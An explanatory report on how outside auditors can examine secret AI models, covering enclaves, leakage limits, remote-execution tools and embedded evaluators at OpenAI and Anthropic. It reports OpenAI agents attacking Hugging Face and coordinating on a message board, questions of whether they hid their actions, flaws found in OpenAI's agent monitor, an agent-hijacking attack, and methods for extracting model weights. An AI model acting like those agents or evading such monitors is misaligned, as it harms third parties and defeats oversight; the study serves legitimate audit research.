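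In that setting, Gloria Z finds enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" to physical attacks, side channels and bugs in critical software, but thinks years of testing and more open designs could fix these problems. The root of trust is the harder problem, because every report depends on keys that a few chip makers create. Gloria Z knows of no settled solution except methods that derive a chip's identity from its tiny physical variations.

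A company audit is an easier case in some respects, since few developers could persuade Intel to forge a report. But a developer of the most capable models has to assume that foreign governments want its weights, and such an attacker might well bribe a technician or compromise a supplier.

Some of the weaknesses in the assessment don't involve breaking the chip. The hash in an attestation covers only what the designers decided to measure. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which emphasised settings and environment variables that could change the software's behaviour without changing the hash. A host can also start a second protected machine next to the approved one and run a different model there. Each machine's attestation would be accurate, but neither would show that the other machine exists.

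One reply argued that the essay was wrong about which part is harder to check, because hardware designs are much simpler than the Linux operating system that runs inside most enclaves. It added that a law could require chip makers to let outside experts examine their designs under a non-disclosure agreement. That sounds right to me for a domestic audit law, although it would replace trust in the chip maker with trust in the examiners. Other replies rejected the technology outright, some because companies have long used it to control what people do with their own computers, and others because they expected governments to use any monitoring system for surveillance. These objections are serious but have little to do with trade secrets.

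### How much can leave in the results

Suppose that nobody breaks the enclave. The audit still has to release something, and the amount gives a rough limit on what a dishonest auditor could take. Take a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each:

weights: 10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

The auditor might take away one score for each of 10,000 questions, as a 32-bit (4-byte) number:

scores: 10,000 × 4 bytes = 40 kilobytes

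Or the auditor might take the activations from one layer, 10,000 numbers of 16 bits (2 bytes) for each of a million tokens:

activations: 1,000,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes

The scores are one 25-millionth the size of the weights. Weights can't be compressed nearly that much, so no encoding could fit the model into the scores. The activations are 2 per cent of the size of the weights, which is still too small to hold the whole model.

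A developer can enforce such a limit without trusting any enclave. Gloria Z observes that a network cable has a limited capacity, whatever happens to the security software. The table shows how long each quantity would take to leave through a one-megabit-per-second connection, and through the covert channel in *PAGE404* at its top speed, ignoring errors.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 15,500 bits a second |
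|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 scores | 40 kB | 0.3 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Activations for a million tokens | 20 GB | 44 hours | 4 months |
| All the weights | 1 TB | 93 days | 16 years |

A developer that monitored its connections would have plenty of time to notice someone copying the model. This is strong evidence against the claim that every audit puts the weights at risk, provided that the audit's results are small and the developer controls the only channel through which data can leave.

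The limit is less reassuring for a model that is mostly public. *Kraken* (2026), a study of electromagnetic leaks from GPUs, points out that a thief may not need every weight. Many companies fine-tune an open model with a method that changes only a small subset of the weights, and anyone can download the rest. If the secret part of a trillion-parameter model were a thousandth of the whole, it would be 1 gigabyte, and the activations in the table could hold 20 times that much.

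Parts of a fully secret model are small too. A weight matrix that maps 10,000 numbers to 10,000 others takes up 100 megabytes at one byte per weight. If an auditor saw the matrix's input and output activations, each token would provide 10,000 equations about the weights, and 10,000 suitably varied tokens could in principle determine them all. Those activations would total only 400 megabytes. Rounding would make the solution less exact, but a developer that offers activations should consider which layers they come from as well as their total size.

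Smaller outputs avoid most of this. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained needed only 256 numbers per reply. If a million tokens made up 5,000 replies, the output would be about 2.6 megabytes at 16 bits per number, instead of 20 gigabytes.

### Secrets that fit in a few bytes

The best-known demonstration that ordinary answers can leak part of a model dates from 2024, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They relied on the last step a language model takes before choosing a token. It multiplies its final activations h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

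scores = W · h

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 10,000 numbers, every list of 100,000 scores depends on only those 10,000 numbers. With enough lists, anyone can find the model's width by counting how many are independent. For less than $20, the team recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

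In the trillion-parameter example, that last layer would have a billion numbers, or 0.1 per cent of the model. Nobody could run the model with that layer alone, but it would reveal the model's width, a single number that developers of closed models usually keep secret. An audit interface that returned the full list of scores, as some auditors would like, might reopen a leak that the companies had closed in their customer interfaces.

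Distillation, or training a copycat model on another model's answers, does not require access to the weights. An auditor could do it, but a typical benchmark adds little to the risk. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each make 10 million tokens, which a rival could buy as a customer. The risk is greater if the auditor gets material that customers don't, such as the raw chain of thought, answers without safeguards or unlimited queries. Capping the number of queries and banning training on the results would remove most of this added risk, though the ban would be hard to enforce against someone who had already left with the data.

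Goyal and colleagues cite research that used API access to extract training data. Even a short extract can expose a customer's medical history. An audit that checks whether a model has memorised private records will produce some of those records if it has. The auditor can reduce the exposure by releasing only a count of matches from inside the enclave.

Methods are the hardest secrets to protect by limiting the size of an audit's output. "They filter the training data with a small model trained on textbooks" is about 70 bytes, and a competitor might pay a great deal to know that it works. The AuditBench agent learned something similar from outputs alone when a model's imitation of its users revealed who had appeared in its training conversations. A size limit can stop someone from copying a terabyte, but 40 kilobytes is enough for several thousand words, and the auditor may memorise the important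 ones. Reviewers who check results before release can catch an obvious disclosure but may miss a pattern in the scores that only a specialist at a rival company would recognise.

### The evaluator's own systems

Once results leave the enclave, their security depends on the auditor's own systems. An auditor may hold unpublished scores, transcripts, activations, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and passwords for versions without safeguards. Someone who stole such a password wouldn't get the weights but could use the model until the developer noticed. The auditor's confidential test questions are probably on the same systems.

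A few organisations test models from several companies, so a break-in at one of them could expose more developers than a break-in at any single laboratory. This is true of government institutes as well as small non-profits. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, has tested models from both Anthropic and Google, which makes its systems a natural target for anyone interested in either company, however carefully it guards them.

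A developer can reasonably ask about an evaluator's security before granting access, and a legislature that requires audits could set minimum security standards for evaluators, as the EU already does for the authorities that apply its AI Act. The evaluator can also store less data. If raw activations and transcripts stay on the developer's servers, and passwords expire when the audit ends, an intruder at the evaluator's office will find mostly reports. But the company under audit then holds the evidence and could erase it, as OpenAI's engineers erased the lawyers' search results in the *New York Times* case.

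## Research APIs and remote-execution tools in use

Many outside researchers already work without holding the model they study. They send instructions to a computer that has it and get results back.

Shevlane (2022) named the approach in *Structured Access*. He was mainly concerned with misuse rather than trade secrets. He argued that a model is both information (a file that can be copied) and a tool (something that does work when run on a suitable computer), and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires controls on who uses the model and for what, as well as controls that stop users from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI could cut off a user or withdraw a feature, but a developer cannot recall a model file after publishing it.

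Microsoft researchers released only part of a chatbot called DialoGPT. They published the model but withheld the code that generated its replies, because the replies were often offensive. Anyone who found substitute code online could then run the full chatbot.

Shevlane also suggested letting academics run interpretability tests on private models without getting copies of them, which is close to the white-box audits that people now propose. But the controls that stop a customer from misusing a model also let the developer watch every test an auditor runs and refuse the ones it dislikes. To a similar criticism, that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, Shevlane replied that governments or other bodies could decide who gets access.

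*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a related idea, structured transparency, which means controlling who can learn what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. The paper also explains why most sharing gives less control. Anyone who receives a copy can do what they like with it. Facts come bundled together, as when a driver's licence shows a barman your address as well as your age. Appointing a trusted overseer only creates another party that knows everything.

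They predicted that claims to need a copy of someone's data to process it would lose legitimacy as the tools matured. The enclave prototypes and pilots have since confirmed this for benchmark audits.

### What developers offer

Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed research APIs in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). These would give outside researchers more access than paying customers get, such as output scores and fine-tuning. Developers have provided parts of this, mostly as ordinary products. OpenAI's API has returned the probabilities of up to 20 likely next tokens for some models, and both OpenAI and Google have let customers fine-tune some models. Because these are commercial features, a company can withdraw them or leave them out of its newest model.

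Developers have been more protective of reasoning traces. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Yet METR received the raw chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a model without the usual safeguards. A developer can therefore withhold commercially valuable information from customers and still share it with an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

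It is hard to tell how typical METR's terms were. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Most of these offers do not include access to activations. According to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF)'s *The Fabric*, commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini provide only black-box access. NDIF, which is funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers observe and alter the computation inside open models.

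### One request, step by step

NDIF's users write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with an experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in which switching on three neurons makes the model reverse its meaning and produce "lie" instead of "truth". A remote request works like this:

1. The researcher downloads a description of the model to a laptop. It gives the model's structure but contains none of the weights.
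2. The researcher writes a few lines of code. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the", set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in the layer numbered 16 to a value of 10 at the last token, and ask to save the model's output.
3. NNsight records these instructions without running them, and converts them into a file in JSON, a common text format.
4. The laptop sends the file to NDIF, which passes it to the machines that already have the model loaded. If the model is too big for one machine, each machine receives all the instructions and applies them to its share of the weights.
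5. The machines run the model, overwrite the three values when they reach that layer, and carry on to the end.
6. NDIF stores the saved output and notifies the laptop, which downloads it.
7. The researcher's own code picks the next token with the highest score.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the recorded instructions an intervention graph. Each intervention has three parts,

I = {C′, G, S}

where C′ is the researcher's added calculation, G is the set of "getters" that carry values from the model into that calculation, and S is the set of "setters" that carry results back into the model. The example above needs only a setter, because the researcher supplies the value 10. An experiment that reads layer 10 and uses the result to change layer 16 needs both. The graph can't contain loops, so a researcher can't read layer 16 and use the result to change layer 10 in the same pass.

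With NNsight, many people can use one copy of a model at once because nobody's changes are permanent. Garçon, an internal tool that Anthropic built by 2021, also lets researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster, but they can run any code they like, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NNsight represents experiments as graphs built from a fixed set of mathematical operations, which makes it harder to slip in malicious code. Even so, a server that runs outsiders' experiments gives an attacker more ways to attack it than one that accepts only text.

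At least one frontier developer built Garçon for its own staff, which makes it harder for any developer to claim that remote access to model internals is technically impractical. The remaining objection is that outsiders can't be trusted with that access.

### Models, users and limits

NDIF is free and runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. The largest model, DeepSeek R1, has 671 billion parameters. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. Some of the researchers may have run NNsight on their own computers, so the count may overstate use of the remote service.

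Anyone can install NNsight, but the computing time that the US government pays for is open only to researchers, teachers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A European regulator couldn't count on that computing time but could set up its own service, because the server software is also free.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF mainly to save researchers money and engineering work. They examined 184 papers on the internals of language models and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 still studied weak models, defined as those scoring below 40 per cent on the MMLU knowledge test. In speed tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, sending an experiment to NDIF added roughly the same delay whatever the model's size. Experiments on models of 3 billion parameters or more ran faster on NDIF than on the team's own computing node. NDIF keeps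 the models loaded, so researchers don't have to wait for the weights to load, which takes longer for bigger models.

NDIF is good evidence that remote access to activations works on large models and that researchers will use it. A developer could hardly argue that auditors need a copy of the weights to train a lie detector on a model's hidden layers. But every model NDIF hosts is public, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the absence of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation. They say companies could feasibly adopt the design and still keep their weights secret. No company has tested this claim on NDIF, and the published design would need substantial changes before one could.

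### Adapting the tools to a secret model

NDIF gives users a copy of the shared model's parameters so that they can't tamper with the original. This protects other users' experiments but doesn't keep the parameters secret. NDIF says NNsight can access model parameters, which is harmless when anyone can download them from Meta.

A developer could block requests to save weights, but a researcher who can overwrite activations could still work out the weights from a layer's outputs. The small matrix in the earlier proof example has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4). If the researcher sets the layer's input to (1, 0), the output is the matrix's first column, (2, 3). Setting it to (0, 1) gives the second column, (1, 4). The layer in the Llama experiment takes 14,336 input values, so 14,336 chosen input vectors would reveal all of its weights, apart from rounding. The saved outputs would take up about 117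 megabytes at two bytes per number. A developer would therefore have to restrict which values a researcher can overwrite, as well as which ones they can save. Tools that only read activations can also leak weights, but more slowly.

The example request also returned about 640,000 numbers, though the researcher needed only one word. It saved a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary at every position in the prompt. Complete lists of scores like these can reveal a model's last layer. If the researcher's code had picked the top word on the server, it could have returned a single number.

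NNsight already lets researchers return only the final measurement, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recommend doing so for speed. Petals, an older service, sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then receives the edited versions. NDIF edits them on the server and can return just the final measurement, which made it much faster than Petals in their comparison. A strict limit on saved results would therefore do little harm to an experiment with a clear question, but it would be a bigger problem for an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for and wants to browse the activations first.

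The model's architecture would be harder to hide, because the researcher's laptop needs the description from step 1 to identify the model's layers, and that description includes much of what a developer might want to keep secret. In their account of the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2, Trask and colleagues suggested that NNsight might let outsiders propose tests without seeing the architecture. For that to work, the developer would have to replace the full description with something vaguer, such as a few unlabelled points where the auditor can read activations.

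Structured transparency has five requirements, which give a fair idea of how far the published service is from one that could handle secrets on both sides:

| Requirement | In an audit | NDIF as published |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Neither side sees the other's secrets during the test | Weights can stay on the server, but the host can read the researcher's prompts and code |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out the secrets from the results | Researchers choose what to save |
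| Input verification | The auditor can confirm which model ran | Users trust the host, or compare with their own copy of the open model |
| Output verification | The auditor can confirm that the test ran as written | Users trust the host, or repeat the test elsewhere |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | The model's provider decides who may use it, and NDIF runs the server |

The verification rows matter most when the developer is hostile, because an auditor of a secret model can't repeat the test on other hardware. The auditor can specify the test with NNsight, but would need an enclave or a cryptographic proof to guarantee that the server ran it as specified.

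### Recommendation algorithms at Twitter, LinkedIn and Dailymotion

Social media companies have let outsiders test secret systems. In May 2022 Twitter began working with OpenMined to find out whether outside researchers who did not receive users' data could reproduce its study of how its timeline amplified political content. Elon Musk bought the company that October and in November dismissed nearly all of the team that had sponsored the work, which shows that a change of ownership can end even a technically sound arrangement.

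Also in 2022, OpenMined joined New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft in the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The Christchurch Call is an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. Its members wanted to let independent researchers study whether recommendation algorithms steer people toward extremist material. The trials took place at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at the video site Dailymotion. Researchers and company staff used PySyft, with the same mock data and code review routine as the later GPT-2 pilot.

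These trials are better evidence on confidentiality than NDIF is, since the companies had live products and real users' data to protect. But the trials mainly tested the tools rather than investigating the companies, which could refuse any query. The questions also suited the method, because a few totals can show how often an algorithm recommends a type of video while revealing little about how the algorithm works. An auditor who wants to know why a language model deceives its users needs much more detail.

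OpenMined's work with platforms led to work on AI testing. In 2023, the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, named it one of 11 partner organisations, and OpenMined agreed to develop infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations. In 2024, OpenMined carried out the GPT-2 rehearsal with Anthropic.

### Europe's data-access rules for platforms

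The EU has made some access to platforms compulsory. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, lets independent researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they want to study the serious risks these services pose to society. The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers apply to the national regulator where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.
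2. If the regulator approves them, it sends the platform a request with its reasons.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets".
4. A platform that asks for changes must propose another way to provide access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.
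5. The regulator decides within 15 days.

More detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and let the regulator require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where they can analyse data without taking it away.

Step 4 would be worth copying in an AI audit law because it requires a company that invokes trade secrets to say how it would provide access instead. The objection then changes the form of access but doesn't end the request for it. The short deadlines would also make it harder for a developer to stall until after a release. The regulator still has to judge whether the alternative is good enough, and a company that knows its systems better than the regulator does may offer something useless.

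Platforms have also resisted a simpler requirement in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers researchers' access to data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over burdensome procedures for researchers. That December it fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Trade secrets are a weak explanation for withholding posts that anyone can read. These cases suggest that some companies will resist outside scrutiny however little it exposes, and that better privacy technology wouldn't have persuaded them.

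Access to platform data is an imperfect precedent for access to a frontier model, because data on a million posts has limited value to a competitor, while a copied model would give it the whole product. The Act also doesn't give researchers a general right to examine AI companies' models, and it applies to platforms and search engines.

### What government institutes receive

Government institutes get some of the deepest outside access to closed models. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The institute did this work with its US counterpart, CAISI, which had signed agreements with both companies in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

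OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail in September 2025. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without the usual refusals, parts of its internal policy guidance, and the chain of thought of the model that monitors for dangerous requests. Anthropic provided versions of its system with different levels of protection (including none), documents on how its safeguards worked, and the scores its filters gave the testers' attempts. Neither company said it had given the institutes its model weights.

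With this access, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute used its access to find weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports.

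Developers were willing to reveal details here that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which makes it hard to argue that no outsider can be trusted with such material. But government testers are unusually easy to trust because they don't sell competing models and can draw on a state's security services to protect what they learn. A small non-profit that tests several rival companies can't offer the same assurances.

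The companies also had a lot to gain from this kind of test, because criminals could no longer use the flaws the institutes found. A developer has less reason to be generous with an auditor who is checking whether its public safety claims are true.

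## Evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026

In the second half of 2026, non-profit evaluators, usually called embedded evaluators, began working inside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. This gave them deeper access in some ways than the government institutes had received. They mostly wanted to see records and code and to talk to staff, so the companies protected their secrets by older means than encryption, such as company laptops, escorts, non-disclosure agreements and the right to redact passages before publication.

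### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six, over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that the two sides agreed on:

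1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training, which would probably have revealed the most about OpenAI's methods. Narrowing the questions can protect trade secrets quite well, but it can also keep evaluators away from embarrassing subjects, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose an exclusion served.

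OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw chains of thought. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. They also couldn't query the unreleased model that was most involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers.

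Because OpenAI chose the data, the investigators had to check whether it was complete. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to match each one to the transcript in which an agent had written it. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

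An auditor can run this kind of check whenever two sets of records describe the same events. To deceive the auditor, a company would have to alter both sets consistently, which is harder than leaving out a few files. But the check can't detect events that are missing from both sets, and the investigators acknowledge that some of the agents' communication took place elsewhere.

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each, so the three investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $400,000 in free credits, and took no other payment. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Some of the transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the investigators were relying on a model to read evidence about the conduct of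 other copies of that model.

### A supervised review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, in a pilot review that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. METR reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its live safeguards, though the evaluators haven't verified this.

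OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not disclose those redactions independently.

Some of this secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it, including a misbehaving AI agent that could read it online. Preventing the evaluators from disclosing that text had been redacted is harder to justify, because a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two paragraphs" would not help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

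### The argument over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government. The accord lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work.

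Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The signatories want evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. The letter is evidence of what evaluators think they need, but signing it required no sacrifice, and an evaluator who refused weaker terms might get no access at all.

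On 13 October, Reuters reported that the private negotiations had been much less generous. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Both companies disputed the report. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had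 made major redactions.

These replies contradict less of the report than they first seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it kept a right of approval for some evaluators. OpenAI distinguishes between redacting an evaluator's report and approving it, but that distinction depends on what counts as confidential. If the term covers everything the company has not published, the company can redact almost anything an evaluator learned inside. A contract seen by Reuters can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so the definition of "confidential" may matter more than any public promise of independence.

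Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if no one tells them, that their access "comes at a cost". Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew while drafting their report that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. The worry is unrelated to trade secrets, and a law requiring such investigations would remove much of it, because companies could no longer respond by keeping investigators out.

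### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Anthropic published its terms with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them much as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

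Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a system of three tiers:

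- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- The top tier, which METR occupies, adds access like an employee's.

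A company working with an evaluator for the first time has some reason to start with a limited task. But an evaluator that needs approval to publish and hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to be agreeable, so reports from the lowest tier deserve the most caution.

Anthropic said it can't publish all of its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, including information about computing power and training. It compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks, but conceded that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner and can't dismiss them.

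Even so, the terms weaken a common argument for refusing access. Anthropic treats information about training as commercially sensitive but lets outsiders study how it trained its models, so it evidently thinks six people under contract can see this material without destroying its value.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo will test four claims:

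1. Training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models (including unreleased ones), training data, records of changes made during training, and access to researchers who can explain them. Apollo will also receive results from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, including the reasoning and rewards. This is close to a training recipe, at least for the parts Apollo examines. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unflattering.

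METR's work at OpenAI starts by examining misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can query versions of the model saved during that run, and read records of the model's attempts at tasks and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. A further assessment will test the monitors again. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Ideally, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

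Transluce, a research laboratory, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models, using models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside AI models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models while they train. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter quotes these terms, thinks this looks like contract work, and he is probably right. Still, it shows that OpenAI will give an outside firm access to a model's internals, which auditors have often struggled to get, when the firm's job is mainly to help OpenAI.

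Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

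The four engagements with the most detailed published terms compare as follows:

| | Access | Duration | Place and devices | What the company can redact | What evaluators can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face inquiry | Data that OpenAI supplied, and nine researchers | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | OpenAI's premises | Any non-public information, except the scope and terms of the work | A full report, with agreed wording to mark redactions |
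| METR and Redwood, monitoring review | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI's premises, accompanied, on OpenAI devices that stayed there | Sensitive information, and evaluators can't independently disclose the redactions | A broad summary of a private 61-page report |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk teams', without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Announced 15 October | Anthropic's offices and hardware | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Its own findings, with no veto, and criticism of redactions |
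| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | Four months | Inside OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unflattering | Two reports, including how redactions affect the conclusions |

### What evaluators carry away in their heads

Company laptops can stop evaluators from copying files, but evaluators can still remember what they read. AI companies have relied mainly on contracts, supervision and conflict-of-interest rules to keep them from sharing the companies' methods with rivals.

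A contract lets the company sue, but the secret may already be out by then, as Harshaw Chemical found in *Kewanee*. A leak would also be hard to prove, because a rival that adopts a similar training method six months after an evaluator's visit may have had the idea independently.

An escort can notice an evaluator photographing a screen or opening unrelated files, but can do little about what the evaluator remembers from reading a document. Employees with doubts about a safety decision are also unlikely to share them in front of a colleague assigned to watch. Reuters reported that the companies were discussing having their own staff observe embedded teams as they work. METR, by contrast, had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

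Conflict-of-interest rules deal more directly with what evaluators remember, because evaluators who don't work for a rival have less opportunity to pass on what they learned. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed a ban on working at two companies at once. If the ban applied to whole organisations, the companies would soon run out of qualified ones. METR has had a team at Anthropic since October and an agreement with OpenAI since November, and Apollo, now at OpenAI, has also tested Anthropic's models.

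Anthropic's solution is to separate people within METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that other METR researchers can't see the embedded team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also withholds architectural details because evaluators may work for other companies, although it generally tries to share them after an internal review when they really matter. This seems a sensible compromise because it protects a secret that is easy to remember and useful to a rival, while leaving METR able to investigate most questions about behaviour and safeguards. It would work poorly for an auditor who wanted to train a lie detector on the model's hidden layers.

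The separation depends on METR's own discipline, which outsiders can't observe. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents are a reason to keep an evaluator's work on the company's own machines.

None of the accounts of these engagements describes an evaluator passing a secret to a competitor. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the deepest arrangements are only weeks old and such a leak could go unnoticed for years.

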